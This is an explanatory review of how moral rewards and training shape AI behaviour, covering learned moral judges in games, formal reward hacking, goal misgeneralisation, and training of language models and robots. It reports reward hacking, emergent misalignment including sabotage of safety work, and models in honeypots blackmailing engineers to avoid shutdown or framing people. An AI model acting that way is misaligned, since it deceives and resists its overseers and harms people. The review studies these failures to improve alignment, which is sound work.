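| Avoid the team meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
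| Join the team meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

On average, the classifier rated shooting the robbers above talking them into surrender, and beating an informant above walking south. The Playground ratings also cast doubt on one of the paper's successes. About 40 per cent of two agents' actions in Playground counted as normative. But the paper defines a normative action as any action that the task doesn't require and that doesn't make it fail, which would seem to include annoying a teammate. Since the classifier rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them, the 40 per cent could include a good deal of both.

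The wording of action descriptions also affects how the agent behaves. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave the classifier a single fixed description of each action, two of the three sets of descriptions led the agent to the peaceful route in Superhero World. With the third set, the agent mixed peaceful and violent acts, although the game was the same. These agents couldn't choose how their actions were described, but the Jiminy Cricket agent picks from commands that a language model writes, so it could in principle learn to favour phrasings that its conscience fails to recognise as harmful.

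None of these experiments shows how often agents learned to exploit the judge's errors. An agent can choose an act that the judge misrates because of its training or by chance. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to compare the judge's error rate on the choices of trained and untrained agents. This matters beyond games because language models that learn to exploit a reward can begin to misbehave in other ways.

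### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

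A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can't lower the true reward.

Suppose a post office clerk can ignore a customer, point them to the right counter, or help them fill in the form. A judge ranks these three policies correctly but gives too much credit for pointing.

| Policy | True reward | Judge's score |
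|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |
| Point | 1 | 3 |
| Help | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin to decide between ignoring and helping | 2 | 2 |

The judge is unhackable relative to the first three policies because they rank in the same order in both columns. Adding the coin toss makes it hackable, because a clerk who switches from tossing a coin to pointing raises the judge's score from 2 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

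The judge makes the same mistake with other coins. Under the true reward, pointing is a quarter of the way from ignoring to helping, but the judge scores it three-quarters of the way. A clerk who chooses randomly between helping and ignoring, with any probability of helping between a quarter and three-quarters, therefore does better than pointing under the true reward but worse under the judge's scores. The judge would avoid every such error only if it also scored pointing exactly a quarter of the way up. Its scores would then match the true reward except for their scale and starting point.

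Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. A learned judge that is accurate but imperfect can therefore always be hacked in this sense.

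### What softens the result

However, Skalse and colleagues found that if the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy, meaning one that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that their proof overlooked, excluding the special case where the policies' average behaviour varies along a single line.

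Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The theorem guarantees that a safe simplification exists, but a designer still has to find it. The theorem also doesn't cover agents like those of Al Nahian and colleagues, which choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust by any amount.

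A reward is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never makes it. The Playground ratings are hackable because annoying teammates earns a higher score than joining the meeting. Yet an agent that could choose only one act from the table would help its teammates, because that scores highest. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers optimised deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings, and hacking occurred in five. They leave open whether limited optimisation can make a hackable proxy safe. Stopping early may help because the true reward often rises with the proxy at first, but it can later collapse suddenly.

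Other researchers consider the definition too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and should specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy. If the rewards are unhackable relative to that pair, an agent that improves on the reference policy's proxy score doesn't end up with a lower true reward than the reference. This is a much weaker guarantee, but it may be enough for a designer who already has an acceptable agent and wants a better one.

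Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training instead of specifications to optimise. A perfect reward wouldn't remove the danger if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such a model can reverse the ranking of two policies in the same way, and that even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a safe one.

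### Whose morality do the labels carry?

*Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges that its classifier reflects Western, specifically American, norms, and suggests retraining it on texts from other cultures. But even people who agree that an act is wrong may disagree about why. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers which social principle each *Goofus & Gallant* scene upheld or violated, and sorted the answers into 13 groups, such as politeness and caution. When other people read descriptions of the scenes and chose from the 13, their first choice matched the label only 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. The principle matters when an agent faces a new situation. If Goofus was wrong to interrupt because it was impolite, an agent should interrupt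 a stranger only with an apology, but if the problem was that he wasn't paying attention, an apology wouldn't fix it.

Researchers also removed many disputed examples before training or testing their classifiers. In the 2022 study, they dropped 128 of 900 annotations because the annotators' verdict didn't match the comic's. In the earlier tests, they discarded 38 per cent of the events selected from *Plotto* and 44 per cent of those from science fiction because the labellers disagreed. The reported accuracies therefore apply to the easier cases, and an agent could meet the harder ones just as often.

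Agreement on the Jiminy Cricket labels depends on who does the labelling. Two annotators who used the project's guidelines on 42 scenes always agreed on whether an event was good or bad and whom it affected. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) later gave snippets of the games to trained crowd workers. The workers matched the original labels on whether an event was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, and on both questions half the time.

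Hendrycks and colleagues tried to be inclusive by marking an event if any one of five traditions, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the law, considered it morally important. They labelled an act as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it. This makes labelling more consistent, but it ignores how people weigh reasons when deciding what to do. An agent banned from every act with a bad aspect couldn't break a window to rescue someone from a fire. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their framework in deployed systems.

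MoralityGym makes that weighing explicit by ranking the norms, and Rosen and colleagues tested four rankings based on different moral theories. The designers choose the ranking, and it can't represent a dilemma in which two norms are equally strong. But anyone can read it and object to it. Someone who wants to know what the comics classifier values has to try sentences on it one at a time, and might never think to test one about going south.

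## Language models: what moral training teaches beyond its examples

The moral judges in the last section scored the actions of separate agents. Developers also reward language models directly, and people then use these models for tasks that no training example covered. A model rewarded for honest answers about medicine may later write software or manage someone's email, and its developers need to know whether it will still be honest.

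### Testing for carry-over

Researchers can test what moral training teaches beyond its examples by training a model on a narrow set of them and then measuring its behaviour in situations that differ from those examples in a specified way, such as the topic, the format, or who faces the moral choice. They also need a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the moral content, because further training of any kind can change how a model behaves.

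*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions behind such training. One is that good behaviour in training carries over to real-world situations. The other is that it carries over when someone gives the model a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A model that gives sound advice about blackmail in a chat might still blackmail someone once it controls an email account.

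In an unfamiliar situation, a model may act incompetently, or it may pursue the wrong goal as skilfully as usual. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is now dated, since it used small neural networks playing video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It had learned something like "move right", which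 had earned full reward in training.

Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its trajectories τ (the sequences of states and actions it goes through) must on average satisfy

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over the possible reward functions, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that isn't optimised for anything. An agent that runs into the first obstacle fails the second condition. The CoinRun agent meets both, because a skilful run to the far wall is much more likely from an agent trying to get there than from a device.

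Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, only opening chests earned points, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

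In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The training reward fits both collecting lines and collecting yellow objects, much as the Pac-Man demonstrations fitted both sparing the ghost and fetching the dot.

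More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average in that training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as its guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

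These remedies require the designer to suspect the proxy, since otherwise nobody would think to move the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that requires less foresight from the designer. Its agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward information and reportedly learned to pursue the coin. It still needed access to those levels, and a developer of moral agents may not have comparable access.

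### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tried a hybrid of the kind they had recommended in their earlier survey. They wrote moral principles as rewards and used them to train a language model as it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model was Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

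Each player in this game either cooperates or defects. For example, each player might earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector might earn 4 points and the other 0. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Tennant and colleagues compared a selfish reward, the player's own points, with moral alternatives. Their utilitarian reward is both players' combined points. Their deontological reward deducts points for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. The table uses the illustrative scores above and a deduction of 3.

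| Round | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward, if the opponent cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating gains 2 points whatever the opponent does. The deontological reward never gives points for cooperating. If the opponent defected last time, both moves earn 0, so the reward does not teach the model whether to forgive.

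The model learned to play according to the moral rewards, which could also train out a selfish strategy it had already learned. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four other two-player games without further training. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian model cooperated even where doing so lowered the total. Suppose mutual defection earns each player 4 points and mutual cooperation earns each only 1. A player maximising the total would defect, but a player that had learned to "choose the action called cooperation" would still cooperate. The two would have behaved identically throughout the prisoner's dilemma, as a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker do when the coin is next to the wall.

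Other tests suggest that the training had an even shallower effect. The model's moves had neutral labels, and its moral behaviour broke down when the researchers swapped those labels or reversed the order of the payoff table, although neither change altered the moral situation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explicit moral reward can change what a language model does in a game, but much weaker evidence that the model learned the principle behind the reward.

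Two later projects take up the same games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) replaces the reward with worked examples. It calculates what a selfish player and a moral player would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one side moves first, then trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. The moral player comes from behavioural economics and partly asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the standard form of this idea, an action is worth

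(1 − κ) × (own points) + κ × (own points if the other player did the same)

where κ (kappa) is the weight of the moral question. In a single round with the scores above, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 − 3κ and cooperating is worth 3, so the player cooperates once κ exceeds one third. The same threshold applies against a defector. A designer can therefore choose how moral the examples are, although a model that imitates them could learn the choices without the calculation.

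*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading language models of its time in repeated games with an explicit moral context, where a norm conflicted with the model's own gain. The models often failed to follow the norm, especially when following it meant gaining less. A model that learned to cooperate in an abstract game would still need to be tested in this way.

### When learning to cheat teaches more than cheating

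A model can also learn bad conduct from a narrow source and apply it elsewhere. In research on what is now called emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure computer code began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on unrelated subjects. The researchers chose the bad examples in those experiments, but reward hacking could have the same effect without anyone intending it, because a model can discover bad behaviour that earns reward during training.

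MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's own models in a study published in November 2025. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the Anthropic researchers first trained models on factual information about ways to exploit rewards, then applied reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring could be exploited in those ways. The models reliably learned to use the exploits. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage AI safety work.

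The timing suggests that the cheating and the wider misconduct had a common cause, though one may not have caused the other. The initial training on reward exploits also made them easy to find, so the study shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would learn to cheat without that training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies, including further training on good behaviour. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the effects of this training did not carry over beyond situations that resembled a chat. A developer who checked the retrained model only in conversation could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was fixed.

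Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. In this method, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer tells the model to misbehave during training, and the trained model is then less likely to misbehave when nobody tells it to. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that a version of this reduced the wider misalignment in Anthropic's study. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be an assistant that breaks rules, whereas one that cheats on request learns only to do as it was asked. The model can still learn the exploit, because the instruction doesn't correct the faulty reward.

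Documents about reward hacking may be enough to change a model's behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite an earlier experiment in which documents stating that language models often exploit rewards made a model exploit them more, and documents stating the opposite made it exploit them less.

### Rewarding good traits in one subject

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and tested the company's own models, asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, avoiding unnecessary risk and corrigibility (staying open to human correction). A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve areas, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user might ask for help with a risky software update, and a good answer would carry it out in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response,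 and the model being trained earned rewards for meeting them.

These conversations made up only 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning. A baseline model had the same amount of training, with ordinary material in their place. On new conversations of the kind used in training, the model trained on them scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Tests that other people had built for other purposes are more informative.

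| Subject of the new training | Tests | Better than the baseline | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health | 44 | 9.1 |
| All areas | The 16 of those tests that use real user data | 14 | 3.6 |
| Health only | 19 tests on subjects other than health | 17 | 11.3 |

Thirty of the 44 gains were statistically significant, as were 3 of the losses. The health-only model is the clearest test of carry-over because its rewards had nothing to do with computer code. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On a test of general misalignment, it scored 0.877 against 0.840, a difference that could be due to chance.

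Training a model only on health examples can still teach virtues that apply to other subjects. For example, admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and admitting that a program doesn't work are both forms of honesty. The experiment shows that a trait learned in one subject can carry over to another, but it doesn't show that learning one trait brings unrelated traits with it.

To rule out some simpler explanations, OpenAI's researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for being generally helpful and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. So rewarding good traits seems to have caused the improvement, and exposure to difficult conversations was not enough on its own.

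The trained model refused to answer more often than the baseline, in 23.9 per cent of cases on the alignment tests compared with 13.2 per cent, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats compared with 1.5 per cent. These refusals might also have raised its scores, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at the tests drawn from real use, where the gain persisted but was much smaller than on the full set. They don't claim to have ruled out the possibility. The error bars reflect variation among test questions, not among repeated training runs. Two runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, so someone outside OpenAI would have to repeat the training to show how dependable the gains are.

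### Whether reasons carry further than examples

Anthropic has compared training on examples of good conduct with training on examples that also give reasons. In 2025 it found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. They measured the effect with honeypots, staged situations that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The main score averages three honeypots, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

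The researchers first generated thousands of situations similar to the honeypots, kept the responses in which Claude didn't choose the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. They then generated new responses to such situations with an added instruction to consider values such as transparency and respect for rules, and removed the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong.

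They also built a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 15% |
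| Similar dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

Including reasons clearly made the examples more effective. Both sets of examples showed Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas, and the difference remained when Kutasov and colleagues cut the sets to the same number of transcripts. But the honeypots closely resembled this training, so the fall from 15 to 3 per cent is little evidence of how well the lesson generalises to different situations.

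The advice conversations are better evidence that training carries over to situations unlike its examples. In them, Claude only advises a person who faces a dilemma, whereas the honeypots put Claude in the dilemma and let it act. Training on the advice conversations still matched the best result from training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots, using about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of 85 million. It also produced the lowest overall misconduct on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour.

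Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test generalised less well. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lowered the honeypot score without reducing misconduct on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can leave the developer worse off, because it removes a warning sign without fixing most of the problem.

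Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Leaving out the final rewrite of the advice raised misconduct from about 1 to 19 per cent, but that rewrite had brought the replies closer to the constitution in substance and tone as well as in reasoning. The instruction added in the other experiment could also have changed which values the responses displayed as well as how fully they explained them. A cleaner test would keep the same action and attitude in every reply and delete only the explanation.

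The "reasons" here are the explanations Claude gives the user, since the researchers had turned off its separate private reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether these reasons caused the trained model's choices or merely accompanied them.

### Stories and documents about well-behaved AI

Quixote turned stories into points for particular actions. A language model can learn directly from the text of a story by predicting the next word, the same way it learned language. This gives it access to what Quixote discarded, including a character's motives and the author's judgement of them.

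Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when Claude's safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what it learned about how AI behaves from the internet, much of it science fiction in which the AI turns on people. So they had a language model write fiction in which an AI acts according to the constitution, along with other documents about the constitution and about Claude. They trained a base model (one that has learned only to predict text) on this material, then on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could chat.

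A large set of stories and constitution documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the character's thinking as it made decisions, and showed it setting boundaries and keeping calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether this psychological detail matters, since any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

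*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from outside the large AI companies. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because the researchers controlled all the training text, the experiment is good evidence that text about AI can affect how an AI behaves.

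Brazilek and Tidmarsh, of a small group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, compared training a model on documents with training it on examples. They chose to teach compassion for animals because ordinary safety training hardly addresses it. They trained one copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on documents such as reports from institutions that take animal welfare seriously, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The researchers scored both copies on 26 new questions about animals, then gave both the same training on unrelated tasks and scored them again.

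| Unrelated training examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model had a large advantage at first, but almost none after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh nonetheless conclude that the lesson from documents was more robust to later training. The reverse seems true, since the document-trained model lost almost 25 points and the other gained 11.

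The initial advantage is also hard to interpret. The documents gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the advantage may simply come from more training text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, both wrote the documents and judged the test answers. Its documents led to higher scores than those written by two other models, but this could reflect a bias in its judging towards its own style. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the judge against human experts.

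Their control for carry-over is more persuasive. They trained another model on documents about urban density and gave it the same tests. The model trained on the animal documents scored significantly higher on compassion for humans, even though those documents never mentioned people, and the difference persisted after later training.

It is unclear why the lesson faded here but lasted for Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training is responsible, because they added documents to a model that could already follow instructions. But in one experiment they started from a base model, and later training on worked examples still greatly reduced its compassion. Anthropic also reports that the benefit of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was an easier test because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Brazilek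 and Tidmarsh's later examples had nothing to do with animals.

### A character, a rule or a cue

Three accounts could explain why narrow training changes conduct elsewhere, and they lead to different predictions.

| Account | What the model learns | What should happen in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned character | To act as a certain kind of assistant | Unrelated traits improve or worsen together, and conduct shifts if the model takes on another role |
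| Learned rule | A principle, such as not deceiving people | Conduct carries over wherever the principle applies and hardly changes elsewhere |
| Surface cue | A response to wording or format | Conduct changes with the presentation, even if the moral facts stay the same |

The idea of a learned character is stated most fully in the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 and Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on. Text from the internet teaches a language model to imitate many characters. Later training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. A reward for one bad act is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and the model's other behaviour changes to match.

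Several findings fit this account. Inoculation works as expected, because obeying an instruction to cheat reveals less about a character than cheating unprompted. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude but left the choice otherwise unchanged. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about compassion had more effect if they described compassion as typical of AI assistants.

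OpenAI also tried to push its models into a harmful role. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model rewarded for good traits fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336, but that model responded to an instruction to be a careful adviser about as much as the baseline did. This pattern would appear if the model had learned either a character that resists some roles more than others or a rule against giving dangerous advice.

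When the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, the model with good-trait training became worse at medicine, but its score on a general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The good-trait training may have protected the model's broader character, but Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the comparison model had not yet had any.

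Good conduct in OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 seems to consist of several loosely connected tendencies. If one character governed all of a model's conduct, models that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is more than chance would produce, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation may also arise because newer models tend to do better on many tests at once.

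The animal experiment also suggests that models don't learn a single character. Compassion spread from animals to humans, but the documents didn't significantly change the model's scores for seeking power or accepting correction. A rule such as "avoid causing suffering" would produce that pattern, but so would a character with one strong virtue. The character explanation is hard to refute if it allows for such a character.

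Surface cues best explain the prisoner's dilemma result, where swapping the labels undid the moral behaviour. Gemma 2 is a small model and the game had very few possible situations, so "choose this label" was easy to learn. Larger models with more varied training might do better, but they may share some of the same weakness. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools, while the honeypots gave the model tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that honeypot scores improved faster when they added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats and made the background instructions more varied and complex. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, which suggests that the format of the training affects how widely the model applies what it learned. But some of the new instructions also tried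 to make a harmful request seem acceptable, so the improvement may come as much from harder examples as from the new format.

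## Physical robots: penalties for harm, learned principles and learned reasons

Quixote, the milk-fetching robot and the littering agent exist only in simulation. A physical robot can't easily learn in the same way, because reinforcement learning may take millions of attempts, and early mistakes could break things or hurt people. Researchers usually train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to a physical robot. The work that comes closest to putting a moral reward into a real robot gives the robot an ordinary reward for its task and a separate limit on the damage it may do.

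### A limit on damage

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added such a limit to the training of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The robot moves around a home to find objects, pick them up, or both. It receives a penalty of 1 whenever it does something on a list of hazards, such as getting stuck in a tight corner, hitting furniture it has lost sight of, damaging fragile things next to its target, knocking a knife off the edge of a table, or touching a hot stove.

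Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected return from the task, J_C is the expected total cost and b is the limit. To find this policy, the program maximises

J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − b]

and adjusts λ as it goes. Here λ acts as a price for each violation. The program raises it while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the robot stays within the limit.

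At any one moment this looks like an ordinary penalty, but the two behave differently when the task reward changes. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup quickly or carefully, and the limit is one violation per trip.

| Plan | Task reward | Violations | Score at a price of 0.6 | Reward doubled, price 0.6 | Reward doubled, price 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 5 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Take care | 8 | 1 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
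| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed penalty of 0.6, the robot takes care, but doubling the reward makes it rush. If the program enforces a limit instead, rushing exceeds it, so the program keeps raising the penalty, λ, until it passes 1 and the robot takes care again. The littering agent had no such mechanism, so its designer would have had to recalculate the ethical weight after such a change.

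Someone still has to choose the limit, and Zhang and colleagues set it at 20 per cent of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a similar model trained on the task reward alone. In the object-finding task, FLaRe settled at a cost of about 11.6 per run, which makes the limit about 2.3. The designer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary number, but the limit depends on another model's cost, which has little to do with how much damage a household would accept. Every violation also counts the same, whether the robot bumps into a corner or touches a hot stove.

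The researchers started with a model that had learned by imitation. They trained it for 15 million steps on finding or picking up objects, and for 25 million on doing both, using a collection of 150,000 computer-generated interiors.

| Task | Measure | With a limit | Task reward only | Fixed penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Success | 86.5% | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| | Cost per run | 1.9 | 12.4 | 4.8 |
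| Pick it up | Success | 92.8% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| | Cost per run | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Find it and pick it up | Success | 63.7% | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| | Cost per run | 8.1 | 43.4 | 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, the limit cut the cost by 84 per cent compared with training on the task reward alone, and the average success rate rose by about 3 percentage points. The fixed penalty either lowered success or failed to reduce the cost. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched the adjustable penalty's success rate. But on the hardest task, the robot with a limit still incurred a cost of about 8 per run (9 in another of the paper's tables) and failed more than a third of the time.

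The robot's results depended on the training scenes as well as the limit on damage, because such a limit teaches a robot little about hazards that never come up in training. When the researchers trained the robot in single rooms without the listed hazards, its cost in the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5 per cent.

All these figures come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, which picked up objects and avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They show this in videos but report no measurements. Separate software turned the camera images into object positions for the policy, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the policy could handle real images by itself.

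### The average and the worst case

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, emphasises that SafeVLA builds the limit into training, instead of adding a penalty afterwards or a filter while the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training still treats safety as a soft goal, because nothing stops the trained robot from making a dangerous movement. Both points seem right. The limit applies to an average, so a robot allowed a cost of 2.3 per run could do no damage in 99 homes and incur a cost of 230 in the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues report that their training eliminated runs with a cost above 10, but the average cost in the find-and-pick-up task reached 15 when they changed the colours in the scenes.

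Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train on the worst moment instead of the average. They define a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative once the robot has violated a constraint. The safety value of a state is then

V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ)

V is the lowest discounted margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If a robot is rolling towards a glass table and can no longer stop in time, V is already negative, even though the robot hasn't touched the table.

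A second network learns to estimate this value for each action. If the robot's intended action is safe by this estimate, the robot learns only from the task reward. Otherwise it learns only to make its action safer. Subtracting a penalty from the reward makes the robot trade the task off against safety in the same step, and this method avoids that.

A learned judge supplies the margin, as with the rewards of the game-playing agents. A model that can interpret images answers questions about each frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The designers weight the answers by hand and calibrate the total using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Tayal and Nambi found that smaller judges failed on rare scenes, where a warning is most needed.

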